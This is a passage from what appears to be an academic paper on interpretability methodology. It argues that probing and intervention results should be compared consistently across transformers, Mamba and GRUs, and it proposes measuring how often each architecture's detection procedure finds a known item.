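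Pluralism convincingly explains why researchers use several concepts, but it doesn't justify switching concepts in the middle of a comparison. Suppose one team uses a probe to find a property in a transformer, and another team edits Mamba's state and sees no effect. If they conclude that only the transformer represents the property, they have compared the information one network contains with the information the other uses. Pluralists should object to this too. The nine requirements are meant for claims that explain a network's behaviour. Someone interested only in usable information could drop the ones about interventions, but would still need fixed maps, untrained controls and a comparison between seeds.

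### Neutral definitions and neutral procedures

Another objection is that any choice of readers and maps already favours some networks. Baker and colleagues accept that conclusions about format and content depend on hypotheses about a system's goals and how its parts serve them. Researchers who use one set of maps for transformers and another for GRUs, as Geiger and colleagues would allow, may also seem to have given up on a common standard.

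However, a definition can apply the same rule to everything and still give different results. If "edible" means "digestible by the animal in question", grass is edible for cows but not for people, and the definition favours neither. The combined criterion works the same way, because it refers to "a later part of the network" without saying what that part must be like. Requiring linear decoding would be like calling food edible only if people could digest it.

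A neutral definition of this kind seems attainable for claims about behaviour. It has to leave open the task and how much counts as the reader. Two researchers who choose differently may disagree about the same state, but they can say how their choices differ and apply both to every network.

A neutral procedure for measuring representations is much harder to achieve. Cutting the link between two tokens is easier in a transformer than in Mamba, and a hybrid model has more places to hold a second copy of a representation than a GRU does. Researchers have also spent far longer improving their tools on transformers. With the same effort, they will therefore find a representation more easily in some networks than in others.

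Researchers could measure this bias even if they can't remove it. They could train each architecture on tasks that force it to store a known item, then record how often their procedure finds that item. Suppose it does so in 95% of transformers and 60% of Mamba models, and never reports an item that isn't there. A negative result would then be much weaker evidence in Mamba, even though the definition is the same for both. If we initially give a property a 50% chance of being represented, a negative result lowers that to about 5% for a transformer but about 29% for Mamba.
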